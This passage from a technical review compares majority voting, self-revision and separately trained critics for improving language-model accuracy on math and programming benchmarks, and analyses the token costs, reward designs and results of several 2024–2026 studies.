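For voting, they sampled 64 solutions to each question and took majority votes over random subsets. For revision, the model answered the same question repeatedly until it had written eight solutions, and they ran this chain eight times. In one version the model saw all its earlier solutions, and in the other only the latest. Because the model's full thinking is very long, the chain passed on only the written solution, usually 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and for some models a summary of the thinking.

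They also compared two prompts for a new answer. One was "Please re-answer." The other asked the model to review its previous response, find problems and use them to improve its answer, which is self-critique in a single call, with no separate text from a critic.

Voting was more accurate than revision for the same number of solutions, and its lead was largest with the Qwen3 and distilled models. Revision worked slightly better when the model saw only its latest solution than when it saw all of them. Simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to criticize its own work. With self-criticism, accuracy did not rise reliably with more rounds and fell in some cases, including with Qwen3.

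The comparison favours voting because it matches the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens. Later solutions in a chain contain less thinking, so a chain of eight generates fewer tokens than eight votes. Suppose the opening solution takes 10,000 tokens and each of the seven revisions takes 3,000. The chain takes 31,000 tokens, about as many as three votes, so the fair comparison is with a vote over three solutions. Counting the tokens that the model rereads would close part of this gap. But if revision lowers accuracy below that of the opening solution, it is not worthwhile however the tokens are counted.

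### Why the revisions fell behind

Gu and colleagues tested three possible causes: voting combines several answers while a chain of revisions returns only its last one, a model that revises has to process more text, and a model that is given its earlier solutions may explore fewer alternatives.

A majority vote over the solutions within each chain, taken to test the effect of voting, smoothed the accuracy curve but did not raise it. With few solutions, the vote sometimes lowered accuracy. With a perfect judge choosing among the solutions, the gap between the methods remained and in some cases grew, so the chains must have contained right answers less often than the independent samples did.

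The length of the input could not explain this either. When a model saw only its latest solution, its input was about as long as for an independent sample, but it still did worse. Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer programming questions with unrelated program code placed in front of them. A single solution was right 62.2 per cent of the time without the extra code, and 61.2 to 63.2 per cent of the time with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight solutions was right for 77.8 per cent of questions without the extra code and 74.9 to 79.6 per cent with it. This experiment covers only programming and harmless filler. A long input full of the model's own mistakes could still mislead it, but through its content rather than its length.

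Several results support the remaining explanation, reduced exploration. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on average when it had up to eight earlier solutions to review, even though it had no limit on thinking. Gu and colleagues found that thinking shortened in the same way on AIME, and call this "laziness".

On one AIME question, Qwen3-14B made the same mistake in its seventh and eighth solutions. The question asks how many ordered triples of positive integers a, b and c, none larger than 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷, with the answer given as the remainder after division by 1,000. The seventh solution assumed that the sums of cubes are spread evenly over all remainders, which gives 3¹⁸/3⁷ = 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples and an answer of 147. The eighth repeated the argument almost word for word. The correct answer is 735. A quick check of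 remainders after division by 9 would have exposed the error. Cubes leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 8, so 7 in 27 sums are multiples of 9, while an even spread would give 3 in 27.

Gu and colleagues measured how similar solutions were by turning each one into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and comparing the embeddings. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The table gives the average similarity for mathematics, using an OpenAI embedding model.

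| Model | Independent solutions | Latest solution in view | All solutions in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 0.867 | 0.920 | not tested |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 0.905 | 0.933 | not tested |

All the scores are high because every solution addresses the same question, but revised solutions were more similar to each other than independent ones in every row. A second embedding model from Google gave the same ordering. The measure compares the wording and content of whole solutions, so it does not show how often the final answers matched.

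An experiment on programming questions fits this account. Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash some earlier solutions and then sampled several new ones independently. A single new solution was better when the model had seen more earlier ones, but the best of many new solutions was better when it had seen only the question. Seeing earlier solutions also made the new ones less varied.

Gu and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B for a mechanism behind the loss of variety. Induction heads are components of language models that find earlier occurrences of similar text and help the model continue in the same way. While the model wrote a new solution, these heads pointed to matching passages in the earlier ones, whether those were right, wrong or mixed. The evidence is a few attention maps, and the researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether variety returned.

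More informative feedback narrowed the gap. When the models revised their programs after seeing the errors from every test, including tests that are normally hidden, revision matched independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14B distilled model, but not for the 7B one. Gu and colleagues note that such feedback is hard to get in mathematics.

### A study in which revision won

Sharma and Chopra (2025) found the reverse in *The Sequential Edge*. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each model either wrote three, six or nine independent solutions, which were put to a vote, or revised its answer over the same number of steps. Each solution or step could use at most 4,096 tokens. Revision was ahead in 43 of 45 configurations. Its largest lead was for Qwen3-235B with six steps on AIME 2025, where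 revision scored 76.7 per cent and voting 30.0 per cent.

After the opening step, the model was prompted to continue its analysis, look for gaps or errors in its previous reasoning and verify its approach, with all its earlier reasoning still in its context. This setup is more like one long chain of reasoning with interruptions than the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the context included little or none of the model's earlier thinking.

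On the two AIME papers alone, revision won 29 of 30 comparisons and tied the other. Its lead varied greatly between models. The table shows each model's average accuracy, in per cent, over the six AIME configurations.

| Model | Revision | Voting | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.0 | 48.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 66.7 | 55.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 68.3 | 38.3 | 30.0 |
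| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 70.0 | 35.6 | 34.4 |

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are reasoning models. The other three are "Instruct" versions, tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. The two largest leads, both about 30 points or more, therefore come from models outside the class that Gu and colleagues studied.

The results for GPT-OSS are also less reliable than they look. The paper's main results give GPT-OSS-20B 60.0 per cent on AIME 2025 with six steps, 13.3 points ahead of voting. But in a separate comparison of seven ways to combine the answers from those steps, none scores above 50.0 per cent for the same configuration. Sharma and Chopra do not explain the difference. Using that comparison's figures for a simple majority vote over the steps, the two GPT-OSS models lead ordinary voting by an average of only 2.5 points across eight AIME comparisons, with five wins, two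 losses and one tie.

For the other three models, the main figures on AIME match a weighted vote that the paper introduces. This vote gives a step more weight when its tokens have lower entropy, meaning the model was more certain of them. The weighting would have helped the independent votes as well. It raised their score by 3.3 points, or one question in 30, in four AIME configurations that Sharma and Chopra tested.

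### What explains the disagreement

The three studies of reasoning at length differ in almost every part of the set-up that could matter.

| | Gu and colleagues | Sharma and Chopra | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models | Two reasoning models, three Instruct models | Reasoning models |
| Token limit | 32,000 in context; none set for Gemini's thinking | 4,096 per solution or step | 32,000 per solution |
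| Carried forward | Written solutions, at most with a summary of the thinking | All earlier reasoning | The chain without its final answer |
| Matched between methods | Number of solutions | Token limits | Generated tokens |
| AIME questions | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| More accurate on AIME | Voting | Revision | Voting, except at small budgets |

The token limit is the most likely source of the large leads. Zeng and colleagues varied the limit for reasoning models on AIME and found that accuracy fell sharply below about 16,000 tokens. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, each of the six solutions in a vote had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while six steps of revision gave the model up to 24,576 tokens for one line of reasoning. The program left attempts without a readable answer out of the vote, but a revising model could continue from where it stopped. Much of the gain from revision may therefore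 come from having room to finish, as Chen, Qu and Wang found for self-critique.

Qwen3-235B's accuracy fits this reading. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0 per cent with three steps, which allow 12,288 tokens, 76.7 per cent with six, and 70.0 per cent with nine. Most of the gain came as the total passed the threshold of about 16,000 tokens. The same model's accuracy with voting rose only from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent. Comparison with Ma and Zhang's results also gives some support, although their questions came from a wider range of contests. The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 84.2 per cent in their vote over 16 solutions, while voting with the Instruct version averaged 38.3 per cent under the 4,096-token limit.

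Revision had its smallest leads over voting with the GPT-OSS reasoning models. If the limit fully explained revision's advantage, those leads should have been the largest, because the limit should hurt voting most for models that write the longest chains. Sharma and Chopra do not report how many solutions the limit cut off, so it remains unclear how much the limit explains. Two further runs with the same models would settle much of this question: one uninterrupted chain with a limit of 24,576 tokens, and a vote over solutions with a limit well above 16,000 tokens.

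Gu and colleagues gave revision fewer tokens than voting, which favours voting. Sharma and Chopra matched the maximum output, but their revising model also rereads its earlier reasoning at every step. If every step uses its full allowance, six steps involve reading about 61,000 tokens of earlier reasoning and writing 24,576, while nine steps involve reading about 147,000 and writing about 37,000. The 30-point leads for revision are still too large to be explained by how the budgets were matched, since a vote over nine solutions by either Qwen model scored well below three steps of revision on AIME 2025.

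Forced length alone cannot account for the difference either. Sharma and Chopra mention "budget forcing", which makes a model use its whole token allowance, only for a further test of Qwen3-30B on science questions. In that test, revision led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. They do not describe the forcing procedure, and for AIME they specify only the limit per step and the prompt to continue. Zeng and colleagues forced their models to continue for 40 steps, and performance either improved briefly or declined.

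Chance could explain the small leads but not the large ones. With 30 questions per paper, the 2.5-point average for the GPT-OSS models amounts to less than one question, whereas 46.7 points amounts to 14. The 45 configurations are also far from independent because they reuse the same questions and models, so the 95.6 per cent win rate overstates the strength of the evidence. There is no clear explanation for Qwen3-235B's lead of 10.6 to 14.6 points on the science questions, or for the disagreement between the GPT-OSS figures.

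### Models trained on the whole loop

Refinement did much better when a model had trained on it. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B to write programs, check them and revise them. They first rewarded the model for correctly predicting whether a given program was right, and its predictions reached about 89 per cent accuracy when compared with test results. They then trained it on several rounds of the full loop. The model earned a separate reward for each new or revised program that passed the tests and for each correct verdict on a program.

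At test time the model writes eight verdicts on each program. If all eight are favourable, the loop stops. Otherwise the model revises the program in response to one of the unfavourable verdicts, chosen at random. When the loop ends, the software returns the program with the most favourable verdicts, which may not be the last, and prefers earlier ones in a tie. This helps keep a faulty later revision from replacing a correct program.

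Zhang and colleagues compared revision with independent sampling on 456 hard problems from programming contests. A single program was right about 34 per cent of the time and used some 60,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, revision reached about 49 per cent, while independent programs ranked by the same model's verdicts reached about 45 per cent. Revision was ahead at every token budget they tested and levelled off at about 55 per cent with 500,000 tokens. Running 16 revision loops independently raised accuracy to about 61 per cent and used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

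The result does not show that revision would beat majority voting in mathematics. Two correct programs can differ in every line, so Zhang and colleagues could not choose a program by counting matching answers. They relied instead on the model's verdicts to choose among independent programs, and those verdicts were sometimes wrong. In a test with an earlier version of the model, the program chosen from eight was correct for about 48 per cent of problems, although at least one of the eight was correct for about 54 per cent. Training on the full loop also made single programs worse. A version trained to write and check in separate stages got about 38 per cent of problems right with a single program, so independent sampling would have started from a higher accuracy with that version.

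The low starting accuracy of 34 per cent also favoured revision. By the break-even formula, equally reliable verdicts and equally skilled revision would produce a smaller gain, or a loss, on a benchmark where the model is usually right.

Information about failure may matter more than the training. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent attempts at AIME 2025 with pairs of attempts, in which a verifier tells the model whether its first attempt failed. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, independent attempts were slightly better at very small budgets, but the pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts. Success means that at least one attempt was right, so the result doesn't show whether a vote would choose the right answer. The result agrees with the programming experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which revision caught up once the model saw the errors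 from every test.

Without such information, a model tends to confirm what it has written. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had Qwen3-8B answer a question, write the strongest case it could against its own answer, and then give a final answer. When asked to review that final answer, the model left it unchanged in 95 per cent of 2,616 cases. Only some of the 327 questions behind this figure are mathematical, but accuracy also barely changed on purely mathematical benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it was 17.5 per cent before and after the review. On Omni-MATH, a set of about 4,400 olympiad-level problems, it was 32.4 per cent before and 32.5 per cent after.

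Forcing the model to argue against its own answer lowered its accuracy on Omni-MATH by 2 points, from 34.4 per cent. A majority vote over 64 of the answers given after the argument reached 33.8 per cent, still below the accuracy of the opening answers. These low scores, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response during training, suggest that the model was not reasoning at great length, so the experiment provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning.

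Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the model to judge the argument against its answer before deciding whether to change that answer. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose to 38.0 per cent for its first answers and 38.4 per cent for its answers after the argument. After training, self-criticism no longer lowered accuracy, but nearly all of the remaining gain was already in the first answers.

More rounds of correction add little, even when the loop includes safeguards. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports results for up to three rounds with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, averaged over six benchmarks. The first round brought most of the improvement. When every correction replaced the previous solution, Qwen3-8B did best after two rounds and slightly worse after the third.

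## What does a separately trained critic add?

Refinement works much better with a separately trained critic than with self-critique, but the critic's verdicts usually help more when they are used to remove bad solutions from a vote than when they trigger a rewrite. In the most detailed experiment, one round of refinement beat a vote over eight solutions when the model writing the solutions was weak, but lost to it when that model was a reasoning model. None of the main experiments shows how well the critics would have answered the questions themselves.

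### Better verdicts, same accuracy

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote critiques of solutions to competition problems, each with a chain of reasoning, a verdict and suggestions for revision. They kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and trained two 14-billion-parameter models on them: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (Qwen-14B below), which is not a reasoning model, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-14B).

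Each critic then judged AIME 2025 solutions written by the original version of the same model, and the original version revised those the critic rejected. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Policy model | Critic | Right verdicts | Accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | None | – | 14.4 |
| Qwen-14B | Itself | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-14B | Fine-tuned | 80.6 | 15.0 |
| R1-14B | None | – | 49.2 |
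| R1-14B | Itself | 71.5 | 52.1 |
| R1-14B | Fine-tuned | 78.9 | 51.4 |

Fine-tuning improved Qwen-14B's judgments from little better than chance to right four times out of five, but accuracy after refinement rose by only half a percentage point. R1-14B did slightly worse with the better judge.

Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found two faults. The critics often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning, and those built on Qwen-14B wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average. Their advice was also vague, often locating the error without explaining how to correct it, or merely repeating the requirements of the question. For the AIME problem about number bases, such advice would be to check the last step against the conditions, without naming the two bases to exclude.

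The fine-tuned critic's judging accuracy of 80.6 per cent is also easy to misread. Qwen-14B gets about 86 per cent of the AIME 2025 questions wrong, so a critic that rejected every solution would score higher, at about 86 per cent, if the test solutions had the same proportion of wrong answers.

Critics trained only to judge did no better in a wider test. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six judge models on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. The judge commented on the answering model's greedy answer, the model revised it up to nine times, and the judge chose the best version. Refinement sometimes beat either the greedy answer alone or the judge's choice among ten ordinary answers, but it did not clearly beat both on any dataset. In more than 100 revisions that the researchers inspected, judges praised clearly written answers that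 contained mistakes and criticised the style of correct ones, which sometimes led the model to change a right answer. When the same kind of judge only chose among ten mathematics answers, none reliably beat majority voting.

Some benchmarks score a critic only on whether its verdicts are correct. *RealCritic* (2025) instead scores a critic on the corrections its critiques lead to, which is closer to how refinement uses critiques.

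### Rewarding the critic for good revisions

Tang and colleagues then trained the critics further with reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, each earns a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$R_j + \lambda R_r$$

The first reward is for the verdict. Let c be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĉ be the critic's verdict on the same scale. Then

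$$R_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{c} = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second reward is for the revisions. The policy model reads the critique and writes m revisions with answers y_1 to y_m, and g is the known right answer:

$$R_r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(y_i = g) & \text{if } c = 0 \text{ and } \hat{c} = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tang and colleagues set m to 8. With λ = 1, a critic that rejects a wrong solution receives a reward of 1 + 3/8 = 1.375 if three of the policy model's eight revisions are correct, and 1 if none are. It receives 1 for accepting a correct solution and 0 for accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a correct one.

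These rewards slightly favour rejection. Suppose a solution is right with probability p, and a share s of revisions succeed when the critic rejects a wrong solution. The average reward is p for accepting the solution and (1 − p)(1 + s) for rejecting it. Rejection therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below (1 + s)/(2 + s), or about 0.56 if a quarter of the revisions succeed. The formula also does not depend on whether a false alarm leads to a breakage.

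The second reward takes a lot of compute, because each solution gets eight critiques and each critique gets eight revisions, 64 in all. Tang and colleagues therefore trained with the verdict reward alone (λ = 0) for 600 steps and then with both rewards (λ = 1) for another 300. They also tried other schedules for the Qwen-14B critic. The table shows accuracy after one refinement, in per cent.

| Training after fine-tuning | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
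|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fairest test of the revision reward compares the last two rows, which differ only in the second stage. The reward added 1.6, 1.3 and 2.1 points, between a sixth and a quarter of the total gain over fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts. For R1-14B, adding the revision reward changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the three benchmarks, but Tang and colleagues did not run the matching control.

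Training a critic on verdicts can therefore produce useful comments if the training goes beyond imitation. Under reinforcement learning, the critics' outputs grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for Qwen-14B and from about 3,000 to 8,000 for R1-14B. Examining the solution at greater length probably improved both the verdict and the advice.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic only for how good the policy model's revisions were. With one version of the reward, the critic protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. With another, which gave most credit for corrections, it corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Each critic became better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

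Xi and colleagues then trained a critic in two stages, rewarding it for correct verdicts in the first and for both verdicts and revisions in the second. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, this raised accuracy from 36.9 per cent without a critic to 48.6 per cent. When they removed the verdict reward and a related safeguard from the second stage, accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent and the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8 to 77.7 per cent. Both studies found that combining the two rewards worked best.

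### One refinement against a vote

Tang and colleagues also measured majority voting and the screened vote, which counts only the solutions that the critic accepts. The table shows the fully trained critics' results in per cent. For OlympiadBench, the last two columns use 16 solutions instead of 64.

| Policy model, benchmark | One sample | One refinement | 8 votes | 8 screened votes | 64 votes | 64 screened votes |
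|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| R1-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| R1-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.5 | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 16.5 | 21.4 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 55.7 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 59.2 |

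One refinement beat a majority vote over eight answers on all three benchmarks for Qwen-14B and lost to it on all three for R1-14B. Voting worked much better for R1-14B, the reasoning model, while refinement worked about as well for both. Counting the correct answers it made wrong, refinement reduced the number of wrong answers by 8 to 18 per cent for Qwen-14B and 12 to 16 per cent for R1-14B. Voting reduced it by 3 to 12 per cent for Qwen-14B and 22 to 34 per cent for R1-14B.

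R1-14B's right answer is often its most common one even on questions it usually gets wrong, so more samples help majority voting find it. Qwen-14B's right answer is rarely its most common one on AIME 2024, and going from eight votes to 64 added 0.1 points. Screening the same 64 solutions raised accuracy from 16.6 to 26.6 per cent, so the samples contained right answers that voting missed. A critic has most to add when this happens.

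The comparison with eight votes favours voting by allowing it more tokens, at least for R1-14B. The earlier formula for a round's token use requires the length of the solutions, which Tang and colleagues do not report. If Qwen-14B's solutions took 1,000 tokens and the critic rejected 80 per cent of them, a round with a 3,500-token critique would use as many tokens as 5.3 votes. Montgomery and colleagues' figures imply about 10,000 tokens per AIME 2025 solution for a larger reasoning model. At that length, with half of the solutions rejected, a round with an 8,000-token critique would use as many tokens as 2.3 votes, or 3.1 votes if the solutions were half as long.

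Qwen-14B's refinement beat a majority vote over eight solutions while probably using less compute, and on AIME 2024 it beat a vote over 64. For R1-14B, refinement uses about as much compute as a vote over two or three solutions. A vote over two is no better than one sample, so on AIME 2025 it would score about 7 points below refinement. A vote over three would probably score between 49.1 and 61.6 per cent, which could be higher or lower than refinement's 56.3.

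Screening used compute efficiently for R1-14B. Under the same assumption about length, each screened vote takes as much compute as 1.8 plain votes, so eight screened votes take about as much as 14 plain ones. Eight screened votes scored 65.2 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 62.0 per cent for 64 plain votes. On AIME 2024 the scores were almost equal, at 80.4 and 80.1 per cent. For Qwen-14B, eight screened votes take as much compute as 36 plain ones, and they scored below 64 plain votes on AIME 2025.

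Tang and colleagues averaged 1,000 random draws from stored solutions, which removes much of the sampling noise but does not make up for the small number of questions. On a 30-question AIME, R1-14B's 3.2-point lead is about one question. They also used the R1-14B critic to screen 32 solutions from QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, and gained 1.5 points over a plain vote, which is less than half a question.

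### Removing votes or rewriting solutions

A false alarm does less damage in a screened vote than in refinement, because it removes only one of several votes for the right answer, so that answer can still win.

The arithmetic from earlier in the report makes this exact. Let the critic flag a share d of wrong solutions and a share f of right ones. If the right answer has probability p_r and the most likely wrong answer has probability p_w, the right answer wins a large screened vote when

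$$p_r(1-f) > p_w(1-d)$$

In the earlier example, the right answer had a 40 per cent probability and a wrong one 45 per cent, so plain voting failed as samples were added. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the right answer keeps 32 of its 40 percentage points and the wrong one keeps only 9 of its 45. The screened vote then returns the right answer almost every time.

This assumes that the critic catches every kind of mistake equally often. A popular wrong answer is probably popular because its reasoning looks convincing, and a critic may miss the mistake too. If the critic caught only a fifth of the solutions that reached the wrong answer, that answer would keep 36 points and beat the right one.

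*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024), an early example of a trained critic, already showed the difference between the two methods. It trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check its solutions step by step and to continue from the first faulty step. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first critiques. Zheng and colleagues kept a critique of a wrong solution only if a revision based on it reached the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it found no error. The trained model was both policy and critic, but it had far more training in criticism than the prompted self-critics described earlier.

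| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, before critic training | 89.6 | 50.4 |
| One solution, after critic training | 91.7 | 57.6 |
| Repeated refinement | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Vote over 96 | 94.8 | 64.6 |
| Screened vote over 96 | 95.4 | 66.6 |
| Vote over 512 | – | 65.4 |
| Screened vote over 512 | – | 68.4 |

Refinement allowed up to eight revisions and eight restarts, but it gained only one question in 500 on MATH-500. Screening gained 2 to 3 points over a vote of the same size. On GSM8K, refinement added 1.6 points, but a plain vote over 96 solutions scored higher.

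False alarms explain most of the difference between the benchmarks. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the critic rejected about 5 per cent of right solutions on GSM8K and more than a quarter on MATH-500. The effect is even clearer in one of Zheng and colleagues' ablations, where a critic trained only on the first batch of critiques caught 94 per cent of the wrong MATH-500 solutions but also rejected roughly half of the right ones. Refinement with this critic cut accuracy from 53.2 to 41.2 per cent, while using it to screen solutions for a 96-solution vote lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

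In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter critic. To produce training data, Qwen2.5-72B critiqued each step of a solution, then criticised that critique or checked the step by another method, and finally merged the two. The researchers fine-tuned the critic on about 4,500 such critiques, then used reinforcement learning on 40,700 examples from PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They rewarded the critic only for correctly identifying the first faulty step or confirming that there was none.

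The critic's comments were useful even though training never rewarded good revisions. The table shows refinement on MATH-500, with repairs and breakages as percentages of all questions.

| Policy model | Critic | Repairs | Breakages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained 7B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepCritic | 4.6 | 1.4 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
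| Qwen2.5-72B | Untrained 7B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepCritic | 7.0 | 2.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 |

By the break-even formula, the untrained critic's repair and breakage rates would improve accuracy only for a 7B policy model that started below about 47 per cent, or a 72B model that started below 69 per cent. With DeepCritic, the break-even points rise to about 90 and 92 per cent. Most of the change comes from repairs, which rose more than fourfold. Breakages fell by almost half for the 7B model and by a sixth for the 72B model. The gains on 60 AIME questions were 5.0 and 3.3 points, or three questions and two.

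Yang, Chen and colleagues also screened votes with the critic. When it rejected every solution to a question, they counted all the votes as usual, so that a harsh critic could not leave the question unanswered. In most settings the trained critic improved the vote more than the other critics, but screening with the untrained 7B model could make a vote worse. Tang and colleagues found that screening could also hurt when models judged their own solutions. With eight votes, it lowered R1-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 61.6 to 60.6 per cent. A designer who has only an untrained critic should therefore test screening against a plain vote.

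Several critiques of the same solution give a more reliable verdict than one. Voting over eight critiques raised DeepCritic's average score for locating the first error from 67.1 to 70.5 out of 100. The extra critiques multiply the compute needed for checking, so voting takes the least compute with short critiques from a small critic.

### Does the critic solve the problem itself?

A critic trained to elicit correct revisions could learn to solve the problem itself and pass on the answer. Refinement would then be an indirect way of asking a second model, and the right comparison would be a majority vote over the critic's own answers. R1-14B's critic writes about 8,000 tokens per critique, which is enough to solve many AIME problems.

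Tang and colleagues took some precautions to keep the critic from giving away answers. They prompted it not to solve the problem or reveal any answer, and they used simple rules to remove fine-tuning examples that risked giving away the solution. They say the policy model receives the critic's suggestions without the long reasoning before them. But the revision reward is highest when the revisions reach the right answer, whether the suggestions explain the error or just state the answer. They report no check for leaked answers after reinforcement learning.

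Instructions alone are a weak safeguard against a critic solving the problem itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues told a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used as a critic, to stop at the first error and not to produce the final answer. It often continued to the end and gave the answer anyway. With this critic, Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 77.2 per cent with DeepCritic. They reported the result separately because it partly measures how well the critic solves problems. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains critics for programming, also forbids direct solutions in its prompt.

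Critic training can also make a model a better solver. Critic-CoT's training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.4 to 57.6 per cent with a single solution per problem, before any critique. Training on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions instead gave 48.0 per cent, so the gain did not come from simply imitating that model. Training on critiques alone gave 52.8 per cent and on revisions alone 55.4, so practice at writing correct continuations seems to have contributed more than practice at finding errors.

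Other results suggest that critics do more than solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues tested theirs on ProcessBench, which requires a critic to find the earliest wrong step in a solution. Scores combine accuracy on right and wrong solutions. Training raised the average score from 49.7 to 68.0 for Qwen-14B and from 68.8 to 77.1 for R1-14B, although it used no labels for individual steps. A model that only compared final answers could not locate the error. DeepCritic, built on a 7B model that solved 74.0 per cent of MATH-500 by itself, helped a 72B model improve from 77.0 to 82.0 per cent. The critic may have become a better solver during training, but that alone would explain the gain only if it had improved a great deal.

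Xi and colleagues came closest to the missing baseline. As an alternative to training a critic, they trained the 7B policy model itself by reinforcement learning. It scored 49.8 per cent on MATH with one solution and 56.8 per cent with a vote over 12. The original policy model with the trained critic reached 58.4 per cent with a single solution, critique and revision. This result favours the critic, but the policy model was weak. It scored 45.7 per cent before training, whereas the Instruct version of the same model scored 74.0 per cent on MATH-500 in the DeepCritic experiments. A critic might add less to a policy model closer to its ceiling. Xi and colleagues also matched the number of outputs but did not report how long the critiques were.

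GPT-4o, given the reference solutions, graded 600 critiques that had led to repairs. It judged 96.2 per cent to have the right verdict and 93.3 per cent to be of high quality. These scores are not conclusive, because a critique that contained a full correct solution might also score well, and the sample left out every critique that did not lead to a repair. A correct revision does not prove that the critique was good either, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful.

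Two further runs would show what the comments in RefCritic contribute. In the first, the trained critic would answer each question several times without seeing a solution, and a vote would choose among its answers. At 10,000 tokens per solution, about six such answers would use as many tokens as the eight critiques behind R1-14B's screened vote. If this new vote scored above 65.2 per cent on AIME 2025, the trained model would be more useful as a solver than as a critic, as the stronger helpers were in Ma and Zhang's experiment. In the second run, the policy model would start again from the question whenever the critic rejected a solution, without seeing the critique. Any advantage of refinement over this procedure would come from the comments, and the rest of refinement's gain would come from the verdict and a second attempt.

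### Finding the fault and fixing it

A revision can fail because nobody found the error or because the policy model could not fix it. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, 32 per cent of them in mathematics. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every one. Every model wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times.

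In one condition, the model revised without help. In a second, it received the whole checklist but no instructions on how to meet it. In a third, it received feedback after each attempt on which requirements it had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Revised alone | With the whole checklist | Told what it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
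| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | – | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

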